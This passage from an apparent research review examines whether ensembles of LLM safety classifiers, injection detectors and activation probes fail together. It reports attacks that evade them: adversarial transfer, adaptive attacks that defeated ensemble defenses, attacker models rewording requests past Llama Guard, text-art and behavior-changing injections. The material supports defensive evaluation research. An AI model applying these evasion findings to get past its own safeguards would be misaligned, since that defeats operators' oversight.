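Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard complement each other well on harmful requests and attempts to extract secrets. But the any-flag rule would catch at most 64.7% of indirect injections, even if the two models' misses overlapped as little as possible.

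Detectors that specialize in injections can also all miss the same kind of injection. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of direct injections, which users type themselves, and kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. All three detectors missed indirect injections that changed the model's behavior without asking for anything harmful, such as an instruction to answer in another language. A controlled experiment suggested that they missed these because they respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction where none belongs.

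Lowering the threshold would hardly help, because the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average score of at most 0.01. A standard check of whether scores match real probabilities can hide this problem. In the test on harmful indirect injections, Prompt Guard 2's average error was 0.91 on the attacks but only 0.06 over all inputs, because harmless documents far outnumbered attacks.

The best evidence that a specialist can generalize comes from a narrower task. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) introduces AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt. In tests that held out each of four attack families in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, though, so the tests show only that a specialist can recognize new methods within its own type. The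 harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, and Fomin's results suggest that this makes the task easier.

A detector can also catch most new attacks simply because it flags almost everything. In Fomin's tests, an injection detector from the company Deepset caught nearly all indirect injections and 99.8% of openly harmful requests, but it also flagged 82% of harmless prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) guards against this by pairing unfamiliar injections with harmless prompts that contain attack-like words.

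### Specialists against general language models

Another option is to ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared this approach with specialized products, using a one-line instruction. The product LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks but only 0.2% of harmful requests stated openly, and Meta's Prompt Guard caught 55% and 5%. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. (The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns switched, judging by its breakdown by category.)

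LLM Guard and Prompt Guard target jailbreaks and injections, so their low figures measure performance outside their specialty. GPT-4 also helped label the test prompts, which may have given it an advantage. Still, an operator who relied on LLM Guard or Prompt Guard alone would have blocked disguised requests and let plain ones through.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor, tested 33 systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found more mixed results. It counts any system trained for safety detection as specialized, even a guard model that covers many harms. One such guard model, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of openly harmful requests with no false alarms. The best general model caught 93.5%, not a significant difference.

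The jailbreak tests compared general models with five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks and injections. One test set was designed to test mixtures and uses 148 attack components in 843 ways, alone or in combination. General models had the higher median detection rate on three of the four jailbreak datasets. They also flagged fewer harmless questions phrased like jailbreaks, with a median of 14% compared with 50% for the dedicated detectors. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95% of the harmful jailbreaks but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. An operator who wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, would consider many of those flags correct.

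The specialists did better on prompt injection. PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69%. But Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models about harm, and many injections contain nothing harmful. The wording of the question matters a great deal. In Fomin's tests, changing the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B raised its detection of indirect injections from 11% to 93%, but also raised false alarms from 1.4% to 19%.

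Some attacks get past both dedicated detectors and general models. When Waibl and colleagues drew harmful words as pictures made of text characters, 17 of 19 systems caught fewer than half of the prompts, and the other two also flagged most harmless prompts in that form. The median detection rate was 43% for the dedicated detectors and 10% for the general models. Biswas found that a general model used as a judge missed the same behavior-changing injections as the three specialized detectors. Newer or larger general models may not fix this. When Waibl and colleagues compared models within the same family, the newer or larger ones mostly raised fewer false alarms and rarely caught more attacks.

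### When category lists disagree

Even a perfectly accurate classifier misses harms that its developer left off its list of categories. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma covers four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. The dataset behind Nvidia's Aegis Guard 2.0 has twelve, and the guard model in *SingGuard* (2026) has 27, with more than 80 narrower types of risk. Adding ShieldGemma to an ensemble that is weak on fraud would do little to improve its fraud detection.

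The list also affects what a classifier learns. Many developers now have a language model write the training examples, category by category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that the list's level of detail then limits coverage, because a model given a broad category tends to write only a few typical cases.

Several guard models can be weak on the same category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against the published safety policies of online platforms. On Instagram's rules, the models' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

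*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared the verdicts of three guard models on the same answers from models that look up documents before responding. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged similar shares of the answers (14%, 17% and 20%), but often different ones. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard and just under 0.5 for the other two pairs. This disagreement can be useful under the any-flag rule, but kappa also counts agreement on harmless answers, so it does not measure how many harmful answers all three missed.

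Some disagreements over what counts as harmful have no correct resolution. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found inconsistent policies across both guard models and test sets, and Qwen3Guard's developers added a "controversial" label for inputs on which reasonable policies differ. Other developers let each operator supply its own list of harms. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its guard model generalizes well to lists it did not train on. Operators then don't need to retrain the model for every policy, but they still have to think of a harm to include it in the list.

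Categories can overlap as well as leave gaps. *AgentDoG* (2026) criticizes earlier lists of AI agent risks for treating prompt injection and unauthorized access as separate categories of the same kind. Prompt injection is a source of risk, while unauthorized access is something the agent does, so one incident can involve both.

### How a router fails between categories

Unclear boundaries are a further problem when a router decides which specialists check an input, because an attack passes if the chosen specialists miss it, even if another would have caught it. Compared with running every specialist under the any-flag rule, routing can only add misses, but it uses less compute and raises fewer false alarms.

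Suppose each attack has one specialist that can detect it, and that specialist catches 95% of the attacks routed to it. If the router leaves out that specialist for 10% of attacks, the system catches 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of all attacks. Perfect specialists would raise this only to 90%.

A router is most likely to make a mistake when an input falls between categories. For example, a request to disrupt a hospital's equipment through its computer network involves both cybersecurity and physical harm. RouteGuard can send it to both specialists, but a router that picks only one may pick the wrong one. An attack that resembles no category could pass RouteGuard without any specialist checking it, because the router may pick none.

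The router may also force the attack into the wrong category. *ProGuard* (2025) tested a similar task by removing half the categories from several lists and asking models whether unsafe prompts fit any that remained. Most models struggled, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini tended to force the prompts into the remaining categories. A smaller model trained for the task did much better. The models labeled prompts rather than routing them, but a router with the same tendency would send a new attack to a specialist that had never trained on anything like it. A designer could send inputs with no clear category to a generalist instead of treating them as safe, but the generalist would never receive a prompt that the router had forced into the wrong category.

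## Does an input that fools one classifier fool the others?

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed to make a classifier get it wrong, usually so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An adversarial example made for one classifier *transfers* if it also fools another. If attacks always transferred within an ensemble, an attacker who beat one member would beat them all, so the other members would add no protection. With no transfer, the attacker would have to target every member, although a single input might still fool all of them.

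The transfer rate from classifier A to classifier B is the share of inputs made to fool A that also fool B. Unlike φ, the transfer rate depends on direction, so it can be high from A to B but low from B to A. Researchers developed much of the theory on image classifiers between 2017 and 2020 and have since tested parts of it on language models.

### Why attacks transfer

One explanation is that classifiers trained on similar data learn the same fragile clues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f of the input x, and give each input a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an opponent makes the worst small change δ to every input:

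E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each picture slightly until a network put it in a different class, then relabeled it with that class. In one version, every picture in a class got the same new label (for example, all dogs might become cats), so anything a person would look for pointed to the wrong answer. A new network trained on these pictures still classified 44% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for normal training. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the classes.

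If two classifiers rely on the same patterns, an attack that alters those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabeled pictures. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these pictures. Attacks may also transfer for other reasons. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and these did not transfer.

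These experiments used only images, but safety classifiers may behave similarly. Biswas's three injection detectors, for example, relied on harmful wording, a useful clue that an attacker can often leave out.

### How much the weak directions overlap

A second account is geometric. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and changing the image moves that point in some direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2017) counted how many perpendicular directions led one network to a wrong answer, and how many of those also fooled a second network. They then took random steps within the space that these directions span.

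| Average per image | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the first network | 44.3 | 15.2 |
| Directions that also fool the second | 24.9 | 2.2 |
| Random steps that fool the first network | 99% | 80% |
| Random steps that fool the second | 89% | 63% |

The convolutional networks, a type designed for images, shared only about 15% of their weak directions, compared with 56% for the fully connected networks. But about two thirds of simple attacks still transferred between the convolutional networks. An attacker needs only one shared direction, and the most effective direction against one network is often effective against the other.

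The number of directions in which a small change to the input can fool a network depends on how easily the network is fooled. Suppose the most efficient change needs only a fraction α of the allowed size. If the network is roughly linear near the input, changes of the full allowed size will fool it in up to 1/α² perpendicular directions. That means up to four directions if half the allowed size is enough, and up to 25 if a fifth is enough. Very fragile classifiers therefore have more directions that could also fool other classifiers.

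Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between classifiers' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the answer changes. They compared a logistic regression, a support vector machine (another simple classifier) and a neural network. For most pairs, the distance between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one, so a step that went a little past one boundary usually crossed the other. Training a network on adversarial examples moved its boundary, increasing the gap between it and the undefended network's boundary from 0.32 to 0.63. The average distance from the image to the undefended network's boundary was 1.64, and the attacks could take steps of up to 5, so they could still cross both boundaries.

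Some attacks fool several classifiers without being designed against any of them. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s toward the average 7, and 7s toward the average 3. A person could still read the digits, but the accuracy of four kinds of classifier fell from over 98% to between 39% and 76%. They applied the same method to detectors of malicious Android apps, which are closer to safety classifiers. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of an app's 1,000 features cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear detector and 72% for a neural network. Two safety classifiers trained on similar harmless text could share this weakness, since making text look more like the average harmless prompt would tend to lower both their scores.

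### Specialists+1 and its defeat

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, designed an image-recognition ensemble whose members they hoped would disagree whenever it was attacked. Each specialist covered certain image classes, such as a subset of digits, rather than a type of attack. They had noticed that attacks on a given digit mostly made it look like one of a few others, so for each of the ten digits they trained one specialist on the digits it was most often mistaken for and another on the remaining digits. They also added a generalist trained on all ten, which brought the ensemble to 21 members and gave the design its name, *specialists+1*.

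Eleven members, the generalist and ten specialists, can output any given digit. The ensemble gives a confident answer only if all eleven vote for that digit. Otherwise, the system averages all 21 members. No digit can then have more than ten votes, so the confidence in it is at most about 10/21, or 0.48, and a threshold of 0.5 rejects the image. To get a 4 accepted as a 9, an attacker has to fool all eleven members that can output 9, and each specialist among them was trained to distinguish 9 from a different set of digits.

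Abbasi and Gagné tested the ensemble on three kinds of attack, all designed to fool a separate network. The ensemble had low confidence in most of the attack images it misclassified, although on CIFAR-10 it also lost confidence in some ordinary photographs. The attacks were static, so the results could not show whether an attacker who knew about the ensemble would also fail.

Later that year, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all 21 networks and searched for images that would win every necessary vote. They succeeded on every digit image they tried, and each time the ensemble gave the wrong answer with the highest possible confidence. The average distortion was 2.50, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each pixel runs from 0 to 1. That was 81% more than was needed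 to fool an undefended classifier, but people could still read the digits easily. Some of the increase may come from a harder goal, because each attack on the ensemble had to produce a specific wrong digit, chosen at random, while the attacks on the undefended classifier could apparently produce any wrong digit.

The ensemble was also weakest against attacks in which the chosen digit happened to be one that the original was commonly mistaken for, although its design should have helped most in these cases. The 33 attacks of this kind needed an average distortion of only 1.86.

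He and colleagues tested a second defense, *feature squeezing*, which combines two methods that its designers expected to complement each other. Reducing the number of colors removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The system runs the same classifier on the original and simplified versions of an image, and flags the image if the results differ too much. Its designers reported 99.7% accuracy on a mix of ordinary digits and static attacks, but He and colleagues' adaptive attack got past it on every image. On digits, the attack needed 23% more distortion to fool the combination than to fool color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it needed less distortion to fool the combination (0.60 compared with 0.95). The combination can be easier to fool because it compares results, so an attack can succeed by making the classifier wrong in the same way on every version.

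Abbasi returned to the specialists three years later, with Rajabi and other colleagues, in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020). They argue that the specialists push an attack toward different wrong digits, which makes agreement hard to reach. When the attacker had full access, three kinds of attack on digits succeeded 14% to 45% of the time against the specialists, 49% to 72% against an ensemble of five generalists, and 66% to 90% against a single network. But these attacks took at most ten steps and did not include He and colleagues' much more thorough search. The comparison with the generalists also isn't quite fair, since there were only five of them.

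Abbasi and colleagues also used the stronger method to make 100 attacks against a second specialist ensemble, then tested those attacks on their own ensemble. It rejected 74 and accepted 26, some of which were distorted enough to confuse a person. The attacker knew the design but not the particular networks, so keeping the networks secret helped a great deal. This does not contradict He and colleagues, whose attacker had access to the networks. The ensemble also did worse on ordinary photographs. It misclassified or wrongly rejected 21% of those in CIFAR-10, compared with 12% for a single network.

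### Three unrelated detectors

The last experiment by He and colleagues is the closest to an ensemble of safety classifiers. They used the any-flag rule to combine three detectors of adversarial images that separate teams had designed. Gong's detector is a separate network trained to tell attack images from ordinary ones. Metzen's does the same job but reads the image classifier's inner layers, much as a probe reads a language model's activations. Feinman's measures how unusual an image looks in the classifier's last hidden layer.

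On CIFAR-10, fooling the undefended classifier took an average distortion of 0.11. Fooling it and evading all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more, and the changes were still invisible to a person. To find out why three detectors added so little, He and colleagues created attacks against each one alone and tested them on the other two.

| Attack made against | Fools Gong's | Fools Metzen's | Fools Feinman's |
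|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The rates run from 18% to 96% and differ greatly by direction. Almost everything that fooled Gong's detector also fooled Feinman's, but only a fifth of what fooled Feinman's fooled Gong's. Adding Feinman's detector to Gong's would therefore stop only 4% of the attacks made against Gong's, while adding Gong's to Feinman's would stop 79% of those made against Feinman's. Averaging the two rates would hide this difference, as would any symmetric measure such as φ.

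The table also puts bounds on how often a static attack could get past the whole ensemble. An attack made against Feinman's detector alone gets past all three detectors at most 18% of the time, because Metzen's stops the rest. An attack made against Metzen's gets past all three between 43% and 51% of the time. The lower limit applies if Gong's detector, which stops 49% of these attacks, and Feinman's, which stops 8%, never stop the same one.

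### Why an adaptive attack can still succeed

The transfer rate from classifier A to classifier B is the share of inputs built to fool A that also fool B. These attacks don't take B into account, so a low rate means only that they rarely produce inputs that fool both. An adaptive attacker searches for such inputs directly and could still find them if any are within reach.

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which attacks did not transfer. They trained a linear classifier and a more flexible, quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of simple attacks transferred between them. They then added a pattern to two pixels in the center of every image that revealed the right answer, but only to a classifier that could combine the two pixels. The linear classifier could not use the pattern and kept relying on the shape of the digit, while the quadratic one relied on the pattern. Attacks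 on either classifier then failed against the other, but an attacker could fool both by applying both attacks to the same image.

Even a transfer rate of zero can give little protection, as simple geometry shows. Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular weak directions, and a step of length d in its weak direction fools either one. That step has no effect on the other classifier, so the transfer rate is zero. But by Pythagoras' theorem, a single diagonal step of length √2·d, only 41% longer, fools both. With n such classifiers, the required step is √n·d. For the eleven members that an attack on specialists+1 must fool, that would be 3.3 times the distortion needed to fool a single classifier. He and colleagues needed 1.8 times. Neural networks aren't linear, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the members shared many weak directions.

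These distortion figures do not carry over directly to language. An altered image has to look almost unchanged, which limits how much an attacker can alter it. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any particular prompt, but it has to get past the classifiers and still make the language model give the harmful answer, and those two requirements can conflict. An extra classifier may therefore hinder an attacker either more or less with text than with images.

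A developer can also train the classifiers so that attacks on one are less likely to fool the others, but an adaptive attacker can still find inputs that fool all of them until very few such inputs remain.

### Transfer between language models

Text jailbreaks often transfer between chat models, but image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between models that accept images. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute this difference to where the attack acts. Models trained on similar data tend to give similar outputs for the same input, even if their internal representations differ considerably. An attack on the shared input can therefore transfer, while one on the representations usually can't.

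Their simplest example has two networks that compute the same function. The first represents an input x as a list of H numbers, φ(x) (here φ is a function, not the failure correlation), and outputs w·φ(x) for some weights w. The second rotates the representation and adjusts its weights to compensate, so any change to x has the same effect on both outputs. But suppose an attacker changes the representation directly, using a change tuned to the first network. Adding the same change to the second network's representation is as likely to move its output in the wrong direction as the right one, and the effect is on average only about √(2/(πH)) as large as on the first network, or 1.2% when H is 4,096.

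Most attackers can send only text, which is a shared input, so the difference in representations gives an ensemble of text classifiers little protection. Gupta and colleagues optimized text attacks against two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher on models built from the same underlying language model. Images may be different. Each model converts them with its own vision component, and Gupta and colleagues argue that they act more like changes to the internal representation. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested guard models with images altered to cause false alarms. The images worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard model they targeted, and at most 3.7% of the time on the others. Attacks that cause misses could transfer differently.

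*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the most detailed study of jailbreak transfer. It covers 20 chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model responded ten times to each of 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. Another language model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is its average score over the ten responses, and the jailbreak succeeds if at least one response scores 0.5 or higher.

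To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and recorded the activations about four fifths of the way through each network. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations. If G is the set of all these links in one model and G′ is the set in the other, then:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

This is the share of links that the models have in common. It was rarely above 0.5.

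Angell and colleagues then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second. The AUC is closer to a failure correlation than to a transfer rate, because it depends on whether the same prompts work on both models, not on how many work overall. No pair of very similar models had a low AUC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so choosing dissimilar models does not guarantee that their failures will differ. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

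To test whether similarity causes transfer or only correlates with it, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and also trained it on its own refusals of harmful ones. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, strong jailbreaks for the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, although the training included no harmful answers from either model.

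All these measurements come from chat models. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers as a defense, partly because developers can update them separately, but did not test any. Similarity might matter for classifiers too, since developers often build guard models by fine-tuning the same open chat models. Llama Guard, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama.

Researchers can also compare models without access to their activations. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 chat models from 24 providers by their answers to the same prompts. A model's similarity to the others helped predict how often jailbreaks would succeed on it, and harmless prompts worked about as well for this as harmful ones. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, a method that combined similarity with the success rate of direct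 attacks identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94 out of 1, but it relied mostly on the direct attacks. Similarity helped most with five prompts or fewer.

Helm and colleagues' method is also limited for an ensemble because it predicts each model's overall failure rate, not which attacks two models would both fail on. Their evidence on defenses is more suggestive. They took an example refusal that worked well for one model and added it to another model's prompts. This reduced successful attacks by 33 percentage points when the two models behaved similarly, and by 29 when they only came from the same provider. Models that behave similarly may therefore share weaknesses, but Helm and colleagues did not test any guard models.

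Some direct evidence shows that attacks can transfer from chat models to classifiers. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts optimized against a Llama chat model also got past four classifiers from Meta and OpenAI that they had not been optimized against. In one setting, the average success rate across the four was about 82%. We can't tell from the average how many prompts got past all four classifiers, but if it is exactly 82%, at least 28% of them did.

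### Using transfer as a warning

Transfer can also help the defender. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) send each prompt to a small language model, with around 130 million parameters, before the main one. The small model writes 20 draft answers, and Llama Guard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags more than 15% of the drafts. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts. Jailbreaks made for a large model often produced at least a few, even when most drafts were safe.

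The better of two small models reduced misses by an average of 32% compared with running Llama Guard 2 on the prompt alone, and the system still accepted 98% of harmless prompts. Misses fell by 57% for machine-optimized suffixes but only 8% for AutoDAN, which automatically writes more natural-sounding jailbreaks. Checking the drafts usually took about a second or less, while the main model's full answer could take minutes.

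This system depends on attacks transferring between models, whereas transfer weakens an ordinary ensemble. A jailbreak that works only on the large model leaves the small model's drafts harmless and may pass. Cai and colleagues argue that such prompts would be hard to write because the two models split text into different units, but their main tests used attacks that were not designed with the small model in mind. They also measured transfer only between chat models. Llama Guard 2 labeled the drafts, so any unsafe draft it missed would have counted as safe.

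## Do the safeguards around a language model fail together?

Developers often hear that they should use several safeguards together. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), for example, suggests stacking them to filter harmful prompts and answers. This advice assumes that different safeguards fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested that assumption by attacking seven safeguards separately and together. No pair failed together noticeably more often than two runs of the same attack did with no safeguard. But most of the safeguards did very little against that attack, which limits what can be learned from their correlations.

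### The experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters and weak safety training. They chose it because they could compare two safeguards' failures only if both sometimes failed. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses harmful requests much more readily.

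Two of the seven safeguards inspect the surface of the text. The likelihood filter blocks prompts that contain stretches of high perplexity, and the token-anomaly filter checks for odd-looking text without using a model. Two probes read the target's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. The guard model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, checks both the prompt and the answer.

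The other two safeguards change how the target produces its answer. A refusal-priming prompt gives the target fixed instructions that encourage it to refuse. A perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the prompt, alters a tenth of the characters in each, and has the target answer all four. It then returns one of the answers from the majority, whether those answers comply or refuse. None of the seven safeguards specializes in one domain of harm, but the likelihood filter is good at catching only one type of attack.

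Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each would block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They then used four main kinds of attack: the plain request, one fixed suffix added to every request, a genetic search that produces fluent prompts, and an attacker model (a language model that rewrites its own prompts). They ran the two adaptive attacks, the genetic search and the attacker model, three times each against every safeguard.

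An attack counts as successful only if the target gives a harmful answer, so this study records a miss only when the safeguard lets the prompt through and the target complies.

### What each safeguard stopped

| Safeguard | Plain requests blocked | Suffix prompts blocked | Fluent prompts blocked | Success of genetic search | Success of attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 74% | 22% |
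| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 21% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | – | – | – | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | – | – | – | 65% | 19% |

At the same threshold, the likelihood filter blocked every suffix prompt and none of the fluent ones. A developer who tested it only on suffix prompts would think it blocked every attack. The middle-layer probe caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the genetic search's prompts, because the search had lowered all their scores below the threshold. The token-anomaly filter blocked nothing at its 1% setting.

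The guard model, which had seemed to be the only strong safeguard, was weaker against the attacker model. It let through 19% of the attacker model's attempts, compared with 3% of the genetic search's. The number of prompts tried can't explain the difference, because the attacker model tried about 24 candidates per request and the genetic search about 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the guard classified the genetic search's prompts as jailbreak attempts, while the attacker model reworded the request itself until the guard classified it as harmless.

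The attacker model succeeded 22% of the time against the target with no safeguard, and the guard lowered that rate by only three percentage points. The refusal-priming prompt, which had not helped against the genetic search, lowered it to 7%. These comparisons may understate how well the safeguards work, because Alotaibi and Ahmed let a search against a safeguard start from prompts already found by a search against the unprotected target. Still, a developer who tested only with the genetic search would keep the guard and drop the priming prompt, and one who tested only with the attacker model might do the opposite.

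### Three ways to fail together

Suppose an attacker wants the answer to one harmful request. One prompt gets past the likelihood filter, and a different prompt gets past the guard model. Both safeguards have failed on the same request, but each might block the prompt that got past the other, so the attacker may still have no prompt that gets past both. A new search that targets both safeguards together might or might not find one.

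Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measure three quantities:

- *Co-vulnerability* is whether an attacker can win the same request past each of two safeguards when attacking each one alone.
- *Co-failure* is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt.
- The *residual* is the share of requests that get through when the attacker targets the assembled stack.

The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to co-failure. As the example shows, co-vulnerability can be high even when co-failure is low. Neither is enough to determine the residual, because some safeguards change the prompt before others see it, and because a single prompt that gets past every safeguard may be much harder to find than a separate prompt for each.

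### The no-defense control

Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ for co-vulnerability ran from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like a serious overlap. If two safeguards each fail on 74% of requests, both would fail on 55% of requests if their failures were independent, and on 66% if φ were 0.6.

As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the three runs of the genetic search on the target with no safeguard in place. Pairs of these runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with φ values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a φ above this average, and the largest excess was 0.026. This difference means little, because the three control values span 0.094 and the typical 95% interval around a pair's φ is 0.34 wide.

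The outcomes of two runs of one attack agree mainly because some harmful requests succeed more easily than others. Eckhardt and Lee described the same varying difficulty among a program's inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated its effect in two ways. First, they used each request's success rate with no safeguard as a measure of its difficulty and statistically controlled for it. The average φ among the 15 pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

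They also fitted a model in which the success of an attack depends only on the safeguard d and the request i:

log-odds of success = α_d + u_i

Here α_d reflects how weak the safeguard is, and u_i reflects how easily the request gets past safeguards. The standard deviation of u_i was 2.73. A safeguard that fails half the time on an average request would therefore fail 94% of the time on a request one standard deviation easier, and 6% of the time on one that much harder. With request difficulty as the only factor the safeguards share, the model predicts an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

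The safeguards' failures are still correlated. Their φ is far from zero, and a developer who multiplied their miss rates would expect far too few joint misses, whatever the cause of the correlation. But the correlation was just as high with the safeguards removed, so it isn't evidence of a shared mechanism. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to find one because all seven safeguards surround the same target model, whose refusals depend heavily on the first few words it generates. An attack that disrupts those words might therefore defeat several safeguards at once. The data can be explained without this mechanism but don't rule it out, since the intervals are so wide that a pair could share a modest weakness that the experiment would not detect.

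Another reason for caution is that, in the earlier table, five of the six safeguards other than the guard left the genetic search's success rate between 72% and 75%, compared with 74% with no safeguard. Comparing two of these five is therefore almost the same as comparing two undefended runs, and one would expect a φ close to 0.62. The result is weak evidence of how often two effective safeguards would fail together.

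The six pairs that included the guard had much lower correlations, between 0.01 and 0.11. Because φ cannot be high when miss rates differ this much, these low values don't show that the guard complements the others. For the guard and the likelihood filter, with miss rates of 3% and 72%, the largest possible φ is about 0.11, which is what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured. This means that when the attacker targeted the filter alone, nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

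The two probes seemed the most likely pair to share a blind spot, because they read the same network and learned from the same examples. They had the highest φ of any pair, both before adjusting for difficulty (0.65) and after (0.27). However, the early-layer probe was better at telling two collections of harmless text apart (an AUC of 0.87) than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64). It had largely learned to detect topics, so part of the correlation between the probes may have nothing to do with harm.

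The attacker model gave much the same result as the genetic search. The average φ between its runs against the bare target was 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded that, by 0.03. Adjusting for difficulty removed 48% of the correlation, compared with 71% for the genetic search.

Grading errors don't seem to explain the main finding. Automated graders labeled the answers, and one of the researchers checked 618 of them, mostly cases where the main grader had given inconsistent labels or none. The researcher judged more answers harmful than the graders had. With the researcher's labels substituted, the control value was 0.59, and none of the 15 pairs exceeded it.

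### How the interpretation changed

Alotaibi and Ahmed first released this work as *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. That version covered the same seven kinds of safeguard but ran the genetic search only once against each and did not compare undefended runs with each other. It reported φ values between 0.30 and 0.75 for the 15 pairs, all significantly above zero, and concluded that even safeguards with nothing in common fail on overlapping inputs.

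The later version corrects that wording. The attacker had optimized a separate prompt against each safeguard, so the requests were the same but the inputs were different. The later version also fixes a flaw in how an earlier version generated random numbers. The flaw meant that searches against two safeguards that blocked nothing could follow identical paths, which made the safeguards' failures look more alike than they were.

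The first version had already found that difficulty explained most of the correlation. Among requests of similar difficulty, only the two probes still clearly failed together. When the grader judged each answer five times and the majority decided, two more pairs did too. When the thresholds were set using outside text, the only pair left was the early-layer probe and the likelihood filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore withdrew the claim that the probes shared a mechanism. With the no-defense control, no pair stands out. Yang, who cites the first version's figures and interpretation, also could not separate difficulty from a shared mechanism in checks on agents' actions.

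### The same prompts for every safeguard

To measure how often the safeguards fail together, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. These were the final prompts from one run of the genetic search, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the undefended target. The last column below compares each safeguard's misses with the undefended target's harmful answers to the same prompts. A value of 1 means that the safeguard changed no outcome.

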